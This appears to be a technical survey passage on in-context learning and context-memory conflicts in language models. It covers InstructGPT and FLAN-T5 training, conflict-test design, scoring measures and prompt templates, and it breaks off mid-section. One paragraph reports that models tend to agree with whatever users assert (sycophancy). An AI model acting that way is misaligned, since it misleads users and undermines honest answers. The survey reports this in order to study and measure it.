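# In-context learning in instruction-tuned language models: what a prompt can and cannot teach

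## How knowledge reaches a model through its prompt

In-context learning means that a language model uses facts or examples in its prompt to answer, without any change to its weights. The prompt is the text a user gives the model to respond to. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. An answer can therefore draw on knowledge stored in the weights during training or supplied in the prompt.

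Suppose a model's training text ended while Anna Berg was running a carmaker called Halden Motors, and Luis Ortega has since replaced her. If a user asks who runs the company, the model will probably name Berg. The user could instead paste a recent news item about Ortega's appointment above the question. The prompt would then contain the correct name, while the weights would still favour the old one. Much of the research on supplying knowledge through a prompt is about which name the model gives in such cases and how the user can influence that.

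### Next-token prediction, memory and context

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around it picks a token (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $q$ thus has the probability

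$$p_\theta(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. To set $\theta$, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. If "Anna Berg" often appears near "chief executive of Halden Motors", the weights come to favour that name, though nobody ever entered it as a fact.

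A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its weights (also called parameters) alone. Context is the text in the prompt that supplies knowledge, as distinct from the question and the instruction. Adding a context $c$ changes $p_\theta(a \mid q)$ to $p_\theta(a \mid c, q)$ but leaves $\theta$ unchanged. Researchers call answering without a supplied passage closed-book and answering with one open-book. The formula gives neither the context nor the weights precedence. The weights also process the context, so how much a passage shifts the answer depends on how the model learned to use passages during training.

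In a knowledge conflict, the context supports one answer and parametric memory another. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this context-memory conflict, as distinct from intra-memory conflict, in which the training text contradicted itself. A model trained on articles from before and after the handover at Halden Motors, some naming Berg and others Ortega, would have an intra-memory conflict even without any context. Augenstein also sorts facts into static ones, temporal ones that change over the years, and disputable ones that depend on viewpoint. The head of a company is a temporal fact, for which the newer source is usually the better one to use. That does not hold for all conflicts, because a passage can be forged, out of date or about a different Halden Motors.

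### Passages, stated facts and demonstrations

Brown, Mann and colleagues coined the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model. They meant that the model receives an instruction, some solved examples or both, and handles the next case just by predicting what comes next. They called the setting zero-shot with no examples, one-shot with one, and few-shot with more. Few-shot typically meant 10 to 100 examples, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

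They deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from such a prompt or recognises one it encountered in training. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, practitioners often use "in-context learning" more narrowly, for cases where the model appears to learn something new. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, ties the term to solved examples. The broad sense suits question answering better, because a news item about Halden Motors can change the answer without teaching the model a task.

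Knowledge can enter a prompt as a passage, a stated fact or a set of demonstrations. A passage is running text, like the news item, in which the model has to find the answer among other material. Often a search system fetches passages for each question and adds them to the prompt, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.

A stated fact is a sentence that gives the information the question needs and little else. In *POSQA*, Shu, Han and colleagues (2023) asked models to compare the sizes of two objects and put a sentence with each object's exact size before the question. They then swapped the two sizes, which created a knowledge conflict.

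A demonstration is an example input with its answer. To have a model sort film reviews, a user lists several reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and ends with an unlabelled one. Demonstrations supply a pattern: the format, the permitted answers and the rule that links inputs to answers. To isolate the rule, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that only the demonstrations (16 for each label) showed which word went with which sort of review. In another condition they flipped the ordinary labels, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative". Here the prompt also conflicts with the model's memory, but the conflict is over a rule rather than a fact.

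A prompt can also combine these forms. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022), some demonstrations paired a question with an updated fact and the answer that followed from it. Others paired a question with an unrelated update and kept the original answer. The aim was for the model to change only the answers that an update affects. For example, news of Ortega's appointment should change the answer about Halden Motors but not the answer about a rival carmaker.

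### The training of InstructGPT and FLAN-T5

A base model, trained only to predict text, continues a prompt in whatever way resembles its training data, which may not answer it. Jan Leike of OpenAI gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if filling in a web page. InstructGPT replies that people went to the Moon and sent back pictures. The difference comes from instruction tuning, further training on instructions paired with good responses, sometimes followed by training on human preferences.

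OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three stages, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out in detail. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good responses to prompts. Many of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website. The contractors composed others, including some that contained an instruction and several solved examples. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the written responses, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. (The paper calls these responses "demonstrations" as well, although they are training data and never appear in a user's prompt.)

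For the next stage the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over a set of about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. Where a contractor preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

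in which $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when the preferred response scores well above the other, so the gap between two scores comes to predict which response a person would choose.

The final stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusted the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the version from the first stage. The team also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training data to limit the damage to abilities that the customer prompts did not use. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

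Little of this training involved answering from supplied text. The closest category, which Ouyang and colleagues label "closed QA" (unrelated to closed-book answering), made up 2.6 per cent of the customer prompts in the ranking data, against 45.6 per cent for free composition. The training also added little knowledge. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put the tuning at under 2 per cent of the computation and data of the original training, and described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. InstructGPT's parametric memory should therefore be almost the same as GPT-3's.

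Google's FLAN-T5, also from 2022, was trained without human rankings. It was built from T5, a family of models in which an encoder reads the prompt and a decoder writes the answer token by token. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue, lists FLAN-T5 versions with 80 million to 11 billion weights. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data, about 15 million examples made by using templates to rephrase 1,836 existing language tasks as instructions. The tasks included question answering, logical inference, dialogue and programming.

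Some of FLAN-T5's training prompts had only an instruction, some included demonstrations, and some asked for worked reasoning before the answer. The templates varied in where they placed the instruction relative to the demonstrations and how they separated the demonstrations from each other. For some tasks, the model also received an answer and had to produce the question. FLAN-T5's tuning therefore included demonstrations throughout. InstructGPT's training also mixed prompts with and without demonstrations, a choice that Longpre and colleagues think other researchers had overlooked.

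### The model names

Studies from 2022 and 2023 mostly refer to models by their OpenAI API names, which are misleading. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's own index to work out which models were derived from which. The table adds the Google models.

| Name | Built on | Further training | Instruction-tuned? |
|---|---|---|---|
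| davinci | (GPT-3 itself) | None | No |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Human-written responses and top-rated model responses | Yes |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Ordinary text and computer code | No |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Same method as text-davinci-001 | Yes |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning on human preferences | Yes |
| FLAN-T5 | T5 | 1,836 tasks phrased as instructions | Yes |
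| PaLM | (a Google base model) | None | No |
| Flan-PaLM | PaLM | Same collection as FLAN-T5 | Yes |

All three text-davinci models count as InstructGPT, but only text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning. Many researchers assumed otherwise until the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected them. OpenAI had mentioned in a footnote that the versions it offered to customers used a "similar but slightly different" method from the published one. Those versions were trained on human-written responses and on model responses that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. A result for "InstructGPT" may therefore come from a model that was never trained directly against a reward model. Some papers are unclear about which model they used. For example, Shu and colleagues describe theirs as InstructGPT but label its results "GPT3-Davinci". The similarly named davinci-002,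 without "text", is a later base model that, according to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, was not trained to follow instructions.

Any claim about what instruction tuning does depends on how the compared models are related. Text-davinci-002 had a good deal of training on code as well as instruction tuning after davinci, so a difference in behaviour could come from either. Wei and colleagues declined to compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT because they could not establish that the two shared a base model. They instead compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, because they knew what had changed between those models.

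Researchers used these models largely because they were accessible. InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022, and anyone with an account could query it. Google released FLAN-T5 under an open licence, so a university group could run it on its own machines and see every probability it produced.

These models are now old. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 4 January 2024 as the closing date for all three text-davinci models and code-davinci-002, and 28 September 2026 for their recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. By November 2026, OpenAI was directing customers to its GPT-6 series and had scheduled GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to close in January 2027. Outsiders can still rerun experiments on FLAN-T5, but not on text-davinci-002. The old results are still good evidence about how to build a test and how a given kind of training behaved, but they are poor evidence about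 what a current model will do. Newer work addresses the same questions with newer models. For example, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) covers GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

Papers in this field use "calibration" for three different things, often without saying which.

Label-bias correction rescales a model's answer probabilities to remove a preference that the prompt creates regardless of the input. Suppose a prompt for sorting reviews as positive or negative leads the model to give "positive" a probability of 0.7 when the review is blank. A blank review should favour neither label, so the correction scales down the probability of "positive" for every real review.

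Confidence calibration is how closely the confidence a model assigns to its answers matches how often they are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 in 100 of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* and *When to Trust* (2026) both use the term this way. *When to Trust* deals with models that answer from a database of linked facts. To gauge a model's uncertainty without an answer key, one of its prompts instructs the model to assume that its first answer was wrong because the supplied evidence was poor, and to answer again.

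Calibrated reliance means trusting context or memory in proportion to how likely each is to be right. If the item about Ortega is the company's own announcement, the model should use Ortega's name instead of the remembered name, Berg. If the item is an anonymous post that also gets the company's country wrong, the model should give more weight to its memory. A model can have well-calibrated confidence without calibrated reliance. For example, if 70 per cent of passages are right, a model could always copy the name from the passage and report 70 per cent confidence. Its confidence would match its accuracy, but it would trust the announcement and the anonymous post equally.

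## Testing whether the model followed the prompt or its memory

If a model reads the news item about Halden Motors and answers "Luis Ortega", it may have taken the name from the passage or already learned about the handover in training. To tell which, researchers test models on knowledge conflicts. They first find out what answer the model has stored, then give it a passage that contradicts that answer, and then sort its responses. Researchers can mistake an error at any of these steps for a finding about the model.

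### Finding the stored answer

The basic way to test what a model has memorized is to ask it a closed-book question, one with no passage to read. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* asked code-davinci-002 about 36,000 such questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. It kept the 21,188 that the model answered correctly, on the assumption that those answers must come from memory. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), whose method most later work adapts, used a looser filter, keeping questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage. A model can pass that filter just by reading, so for some of those questions it may have had no memorized answer for a new passage to contradict.

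Models can store wrong answers as well as correct ones. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept wrong closed-book answers and dropped the cases where the model said it did not know, which were 11 per cent of ChatGPT's responses on one set of questions. They also had each model write out the background to its answer, then asked again with that background as a passage, since a firmly stored answer should not change. They discarded the questions on which the answer did change, which were 3.9 per cent for GPT-4 and 16.6 per cent for Vicuna-33B, an open model.

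A tester needs to word the question in more than one way. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a model with an intra-memory conflict may answer differently when the wording changes. If a model names Berg when asked who runs Halden Motors but Ortega when asked who its chief executive is, the tester cannot tell which answer a passage would have to override.

Yes/no questions are convenient for checking many facts, but a single one can mislead. A model that says yes when asked whether Anna Berg is the chief executive of Halden Motors may also say yes when the question names Ortega. Language models tend to agree with whatever the user asserts, which is known as sycophancy, and earlier research found that this tendency grows with model size and with instruction tuning. A single "yes" may therefore reflect sycophancy more than the model's memory.

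*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used questions with at least two defensible answers. The researchers asked the model about the rival answers in several wordings and always took its most probable response, so chance played no part. They counted an answer as stored only if the model accepted it every time and rejected its rival. They say this reduces sycophancy without eliminating it, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model has stored.

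Out of roughly 13,700 questions, the filter kept 177 for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7,250 for GPT-5.2. Each model is therefore tested on a different set of questions, and a gap between two models' scores may come from the questions. Comparing two models only on the questions the filter kept for both would be fairer, but any comparison with OLMo2-7B would then use at most 177 questions.

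Even an answer that passes may not reappear in another format. Sun and colleagues also gave the models passages that agreed with their stored answers, told them to rely on their own knowledge, and offered four options. Although this should have been easy, GPT-5.2 chose its stored answer 89 per cent of the time, Mistral-7B 63 per cent and OLMo2-7B 56 per cent. The overall trends held when the team repeated the analysis on only the questions that three of the smaller models got right in this condition. A tester should run the same check before blaming a conflicting passage for a changed answer.

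### Building the conflict

The oldest common method is entity substitution. Longpre and colleagues used name-recognition software to find questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. They replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset. In one example, "Germany" became "Taiwan" in a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. The method takes little effort, and the tester knows exactly which words create the conflict.

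Substituting a new name also damages the text. People who graded between 80 and 100 of the altered passages found the new name grammatical in 84 per cent of them and picked it as the answer in 82 per cent. For the original passages, the figures were 98 and 91 per cent. So in nearly one in five altered passages, a model could miss the intended answer and still be interpreting the passage as a person would.

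Substitution also leaves clues to the old answer. Xie and colleagues give the example of a passage in which "London" replaces "Washington D.C.", so that London becomes the capital of the USA and the site of the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. It may have relied on memory, but the monument also points to that answer, and a careful reader would suspect that someone had tampered with the passage.

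As a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Later studies could use this control more often. No facts conflict, yet their model, a version of T5 trained on Natural Questions, gave neither name at least 15 per cent of the time. Some of the disruption from substitution must therefore come from the editing rather than the conflict. The choice of replacement also matters, since on questions close to its training data the model adopted famous names more readily than obscure ones.

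A coherent counterfactual passage avoids the leftover clues. Xie and colleagues chose a false answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it from scratch. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, checked that the passage supported the answer. On 200 examples checked by hand, this second model was right 99 per cent of the time. In one passage, Néma, which is actually a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, an official website lists it as the capital, and the royal palace is there.

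This method produces a smoother passage than substitution does, but the passage also contains invented evidence, such as the website and the palace. If a model follows this passage more often, the tester cannot tell whether the coherence or the extra evidence made the difference. Sun and colleagues add that a model may find text by a similar model easier to handle, which would inflate its score.

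*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a design that controls for some of this. It uses facts from Wikidata, a public database, each stored as a triple such as (Halden Motors, chief executive, Anna Berg). The researchers swapped the last element for a similar one of the same type, and a model wrote one passage from the true triple and another from the altered one. GPT-4o checked the conflicts, and people reviewed a random sample of 200. Because a model wrote both passages from the same template, their style should be similar, and the tester can compare responses to the two.

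These designs usually set a false passage against a true memory. In practice, people mostly supply documents because the document is right and the model is out of date. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They collected closed-book answers and discarded the correct ones, along with any that the document did not contradict, such as those that were merely too broad. One question that remained was which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873. The model's stored answer was malaria, but the answer in the unaltered passage is cholera.

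Tests that use real documents can also distort the results. They include only questions the model got wrong, and some of those answers may be guesses, which would make the model look easier to correct than it is. True documents also can't show whether the model would resist a false one. This hardly matters for a system that will read trusted company records, but anyone worried about forged passages needs a test that includes some.

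A real passage may also mention the stored answer without supporting it. One question is about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The stored answer was Beyoncé, but in the passage Coldplay is the headliner and Beyoncé is a guest. If the model still answers "Beyoncé", it may have relied on its memory or misread the passage. The stored answer appeared in the passage in 32 to 88 per cent of the cases where Llama2-7B kept that answer, depending on the dataset, compared with 5 to 28 per cent of all conflict questions. Such questions are worth reporting separately.

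### Counting the answers

Once the model has answered with the conflicting passage in its prompt, the tester sorts the responses into three groups. The model may retain its memory answer, update to the context's answer, or give some other answer. With $m$ memory answers, $c$ context answers and $o$ others, the two main measures are

$$\text{context-following rate} = \frac{c}{m+c+o}, \qquad \text{memorisation ratio} = \frac{m}{m+c}.$$

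The memorisation ratio leaves out the third group, the answers that match neither memory nor context. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 8 memory answers, 58 context answers and 34 others. Its memorisation ratio is 8/66, or 12 per cent, which suggests that it nearly always follows its prompt, but it follows it on only 58 per cent of the questions. Another model with 12 memory answers, 88 context answers and no others would have the same ratio and be far more useful.

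These figures are close to a real case. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, 7.2 per cent of text-davinci-001's answers matched the model's memory, 57.9 per cent matched the context and 34.9 per cent matched neither, which gives a memorisation ratio of 11 per cent. For code-davinci-002 the shares were 4.5, 85.4 and 10.2 per cent, a ratio of 5 per cent. Both models seem to follow the prompt if judged by the ratio, but their context-following rates differ by 27.5 points. A report should give all three shares so that readers can compute whichever measure they want.

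Longpre and colleagues read 40 responses from the "other" group in their main substitution test. In 47.5 per cent, the model had made up an answer that was not in the passage, and in 17.5 per cent it had picked an irrelevant phrase from the passage. Another 12.5 per cent seem to have been acceptable answers missing from the answer key. The rest were mostly scoring errors, with 12.5 per cent rewording the context's answer ("Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam") and 7.5 per cent rewording the memory answer ("the Astros" for "the Houston Astros"). If those shares held for the 34 others in the invented test, about 4 would move to the context group and 3 to the memory group, raising the context-following rate to 62 per cent and the memorisation ratio to 15 per cent. Forty responses from one T5 model are weak evidence for correcting other studies' figures, but reading a sample like this takes an hour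 and is well worth doing.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the memorisation ratio can also be low because the model never knew the original answer. In that case the ratio is near zero however the model treats passages that contradict what it does know, so the closed-book probe has to come first.

These counts concern a single answer, and models often write more than that. For longer responses, *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) introduces K-Precision, the share of the tokens in a response that also occur in the supplied passage:

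$$\text{K-Precision} = \frac{\text{response tokens that occur in the passage}}{\text{all response tokens}}.$$

K-Precision, the share of a response's tokens that appear in the passage, is meant to measure faithfulness, and a response that adds facts from memory will usually score lower. Unlike measures that also reward covering the whole passage, it does not penalise a short answer to a question about a long document. But it does not account for what the words assert, so a false response can score higher than a true one. If the passage reads "Luis Ortega has replaced Anna Berg as chief executive of Halden Motors" and each word counts as a token, the false response "Anna Berg is chief executive of Halden Motors" scores 7 out of 8, or 88 per cent, while "Luis Ortega runs Halden Motors" scores 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent. K-Precision is therefore useful for finding unsupported additions, but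 it cannot show whether the model followed the passage or its memory when the two conflict.

K-Precision agrees moderately with human judgment. Annotators judged whether 544 responses were fully supported by their passages, and K-Precision had a rank correlation of 0.50 with their verdicts (1 is perfect agreement in order, 0 is none). GPT-4 as a judge reached 0.55, and GPT-3.5 only 0.24. The responses that annotators called partly supported tended to follow the passage's wording with a few details changed, and counting shared words will miss such errors.

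### When the scoring is at fault

Most of the early studies classified responses by exact match, which required a response to be identical to the expected answer after minor clean-up. This suits models trained to reply with a bare name, but instruction-tuned models tend to write sentences. For *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, annotators judged 1,200 responses from FLAN-T5, GPT-3.5, Llama-2 and Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned open model. The sample covered three sets of questions, and the retrieved passages always included one with the answer. The annotators judged 961 responses correct, but exact match gave credit to 22 per cent of those.

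One question asked where the band One Direction are from, and the expected answer was "London, England". The response "One Direction are from London, England" fails exact match and scores 0.5 on F1, the other traditional measure. F1 combines the share of the response's words that are in the expected answer (2 of 6) with the share of the expected answer's words that are in the response (2 of 2), using an average that stays close to the lower figure. The second share, called recall, is 1 here. Across the 1,200 responses, recall had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgement, against 0.47 for F1 and 0.27 for exact match. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking, as it did on Natural Questions, where FLAN-T5 scored 41 per cent by exact match and Llama-2 less than 1 per cent, but Llama-2 led by 59 to 54 per cent on recall.

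In a conflict test, exact match would put "According to the article, Luis Ortega runs the company" in the "other" group, so a wordy model would be misclassified even when it had followed the passage. Recall fixes that, but "Luis Ortega has replaced Anna Berg" counts as a full match for both answers because it contains both names. Kortukov and colleagues used a small trained model, BEM, to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. In the comparison with human judgement, BEM scored 0.54, slightly worse than recall.

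Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by making the test multiple-choice, with the memory answer, the context's answer and "Uncertain" as the options. This makes scoring trivial, but it also puts the memory answer in the prompt, which may influence the model's choice. When Kortukov and colleagues added the memory answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text", Llama2-7B gave that answer more often, by 4 to 12 percentage points depending on the dataset. They did not test multiple-choice options, which are part of the question rather than labelled as unrelated, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

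Comparing two prompts is even riskier, because a prompt can change the response's form as well as its content. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions with facts from Wikidata in the prompt. A strict prompt told the model to use only the supplied facts and to begin its reply with "Answer:". A permissive prompt set no format and let the model add its own knowledge. The scoring program looked for the "Answer:" line and used the free text if there was none.

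The strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 with the fallback on, but to raise it by 0.039 when the same responses were scored with the fallback off. Both results were statistically significant. The fallback had recovered 76 responses, all from the permissive prompt, so the sign of the result depended on how the program read sentences. Testing more questions would not fix this. Canedo reports no figure for the effect and says a sound comparison would need a scorer shown to read both formats equally well, the same output format in both prompts, and separate tests of the restriction and the demand for evidence.

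Canedo also retracts his earlier finding that supplied facts seemed to do harm on questions that required linking three or four facts. He had compared models given the facts and the strict prompt with models given no facts and no restriction. But the strict instruction itself greatly lowers scores when the prompt contains no facts, from 0.299 under the permissive prompt to 0.035. When both conditions carried the strict instruction, the facts helped on questions needing up to three links, and the result for four was inconclusive. Conflict tests may therefore need two closed-book runs. One checks for stored answers and has to leave the model free to use its memory. The other is a baseline for measuring what a passage adds, so it has to carry the same instruction as the run with the passage.

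Many researchers now use another language model to score responses. This works fairly well on ordinary questions. In the 1,200-response comparison, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators better than any other measure did, at 0.67. But the expected answers in that comparison were normally true. In a conflict test they are often false, so the judging model may mark a response that matches the expected answer as wrong because it contradicts what the judge learned in training.

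Sun and colleagues checked GPT-4o as a judge on 50 responses that two people had also graded. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two people reached 0.90 with each other, and GPT-4o averaged 0.79 with them. In one case, the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the expected answer was "Yes". The passage recommended polishing the tooth with sandpaper and applying motor oil, and the response repeated this advice faithfully. GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice was wrong and dangerous.

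The evidence is limited to fifty responses and one judge, and the toothache case mixes a factual conflict with a safety concern. But the bias is plausible, because the judge has the same task as the model being tested and must follow a supplied text that contradicts its memory. GPT-5.2 still struggles with that task, so a newer judge may not remove the bias. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies this problem in judges whose stored knowledge conflicts with the reference answer they must grade by.

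When the passage is false, a judge that relies on its memory will reject responses that followed the passage, so the test will understate how often the model follows the prompt. Sun and colleagues switched most of their tasks to multiple choice for this reason. A tester who wants free-form answers could instead ask the judge which of the two names a response gives, not whether it is correct, and have people grade a sample of the same responses.

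## Writing the prompt so that the model uses the passage

The simplest prompt for the Halden Motors question is the news item with the question below it. A user could also put solved examples above the item, reword the question so that it refers to the item, or let the model reply "I don't know". Each option affects how often the model uses the passage, and some also lead it to refuse questions that the passage answers.

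### Adding demonstrations and retrieved passages

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* used demonstrations to get models to abandon stored answers. For the questions that passed its closed-book filter, it altered the passages by entity substitution. Each altered passage followed 16 demonstrations, each made up of another altered passage, a question and the substituted answer. A model that continued this pattern would take its answer from the passage even when the passage was false.

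These prompts produced the context-following rates given earlier, 85.4 per cent for code-davinci-002 and 57.9 per cent for text-davinci-001. The much smaller text-curie-001 scored 40.0 per cent on the same kind of question. On 7,035 questions from SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia, code-davinci-002 scored 84.8 per cent. Code-davinci-002 had the highest score and is a base model, so a model can follow passages well without instruction tuning. It is unclear how much the demonstrations contributed, because the researchers reported no comparison with prompts that used true demonstrations or no demonstrations.

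They also tested the more ordinary case of unaltered passages, using the search program Contriever to fetch Wikipedia passages for each question. With ten passages in the prompt, code-davinci-002's exact-match score rose from 40.6 to 44.2 per cent on Natural Questions, from 73.6 to 76.0 on TriviaQA (a set of quiz questions) and from 20.2 to 34.0 on SQuAD.

The gain on Natural Questions is small considering that Contriever found the answer for 70.5 per cent of the questions. Exact-match scoring may have rejected some good responses. The demonstrations may also partly explain the small gain, because the researchers left out the passages to save space and showed only questions and answers, as in a closed-book quiz. Going from five passages to ten put the answer in the prompt for another 8.7 per cent of the questions but raised the score by only 0.9 points.

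### Rewording the question

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, tested how much wording alone can do. The table applies their templates to the Halden Motors question. (Their prompts also had "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it.)

| Template | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Base | Luis Ortega has replaced Anna Berg as chief executive of Halden Motors. Who runs Halden Motors? |
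| Attributed | Luis Ortega has replaced Anna Berg as chief executive of Halden Motors. Who runs Halden Motors based on the given text? |
| Instructed | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. Luis Ortega has replaced Anna Berg as chief executive of Halden Motors. Who runs Halden Motors? |
| Opinion-based | Bob said, "Luis Ortega has replaced Anna Berg as chief executive of Halden Motors." Who runs Halden Motors in Bob's opinion? |

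A fifth template combined the instruction with Bob. A language model proposed candidate instructions from a few solved examples, and the team kept the one that scored best on a separate set of questions.

The Bob template is based on how people answer questions. They can answer a factual question from memory, but to report another person's opinion they have to listen to what that person said. A simpler explanation for why the template might work is that it removes the conflict between the passage and the model's memory. "Luis Ortega" is the right answer to the question about Bob even if the model's memory strongly favours Berg, so the model can repeat the passage without accepting it.

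The main test used Natural Questions items that text-davinci-003 could answer closed-book, again with substituted names in the passages. Zhou and colleagues ran each template with no demonstrations, with up to 16 factual ones (real passages and true answers) and with up to 16 counterfactual ones (altered passages and the substituted answers). These are the memorisation ratios, in per cent:

| Template | No demonstrations | Factual | Counterfactual |
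|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.2 | 53.3 | 7.0 |
| Attributed | 16.6 | 41.0 | 4.9 |
| Instructed | 17.7 | 40.8 | 6.8 |
| Opinion-based | 11.0 | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| Opinion and instruction | 9.1 | 29.3 | 3.0 |

Adding "based on the given text" more than halved the ratio. The combined template brought it down to 9.1 per cent and raised the share of responses containing the passage's answer from 59.0 to 79.1 per cent. Adding counterfactual demonstrations as well raised that share to 90.9 per cent. With those demonstrations in the prompt, however, the wording lowered the ratio by only four points.

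Llama-2-7B-chat, a much smaller open model, followed the same pattern. Rewording the prompt cut its ratio from 44.6 to 15.1 per cent, and adding counterfactual demonstrations cut it further to 5.2 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the templates with a question about who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51. The true answer is Lady Gaga, but the altered passage gives the name as "Bosco". Text-davinci-003 answered "Lady Gaga" under the base, attributed and instructed templates, and "Bosco" under both templates that mention Bob. However, the passage still mentions the performer's latest album, *Joanne*, which is Lady Gaga's. Like the passage that put the Washington Monument in London, it contains a clue to the true answer, so some of the "memory" answers in this test may come from the text.

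The new wordings made text-davinci-003 only slightly less accurate when the passage was right. With the original passages, 92.1 per cent of its responses contained the correct answer under the base template and 90.5 per cent under the combined one.

Among four InstructGPT models, the larger ones were generally better at replacing a memorised answer with the one in the passage. But they had also memorised many more answers. The largest model answered 2,773 test questions closed-book, and the smallest answered 121. The larger models therefore had a higher memorisation ratio over the full set of questions, which included those a model could not answer closed-book.

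### True and false demonstrations

Under the base template, 16 correct examples of reading a passage made the model read worse, raising the ratio from 35.2 to 53.3 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happened because the dataset, Natural Questions, consists mostly of facts about the world that a large model already knows. If a demonstration has a passage naming Paris as the capital of France and the answer "Paris", the model could get that answer by reading or by remembering, so even 16 such examples don't show it which to do. In a counterfactual demonstration, only reading gives the answer shown.

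Their other results partly support this. In relation extraction, the model names the connection between two people or organisations in a sentence, such as employer and employee. General knowledge helps less with this task, and factual demonstrations lowered text-davinci-003's ratio from 22.5 to 20.6 per cent. On Natural Questions, factual demonstrations also lowered Llama 2's ratio under the base template, from 44.6 to 41.1 per cent, but raised it under the other four.

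The way the team chose demonstrations may also explain the result. For each test question, they picked the most similar examples available, so a true passage on a closely related subject could mention the answer that the altered test passage was meant to replace. Using randomly chosen factual demonstrations would have settled this.

Exact match alone would have hidden the harm from factual demonstrations. Under the base template, they raised text-davinci-003's exact-match score from 6.2 to 35.1 per cent but lowered the share of responses containing the passage's answer from 59.0 to 43.3 per cent. The exact-match score rose because the examples had taught the model to reply with a bare name.

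These tests suggest that a user with trusted documents should include a few demonstrations whose answers the model could not have remembered. The answers need not be false, since a demonstration about an invented company would also force the model to read the passage, though Zhou and colleagues did not try this.

### "According to" prompts

"According to" prompts resemble the attributed template but were designed for a different purpose. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) gave models no passage. They added a phrase such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to closed-book questions and measured how much of each response was text from Wikipedia by counting 25-character strings that appear there verbatim.

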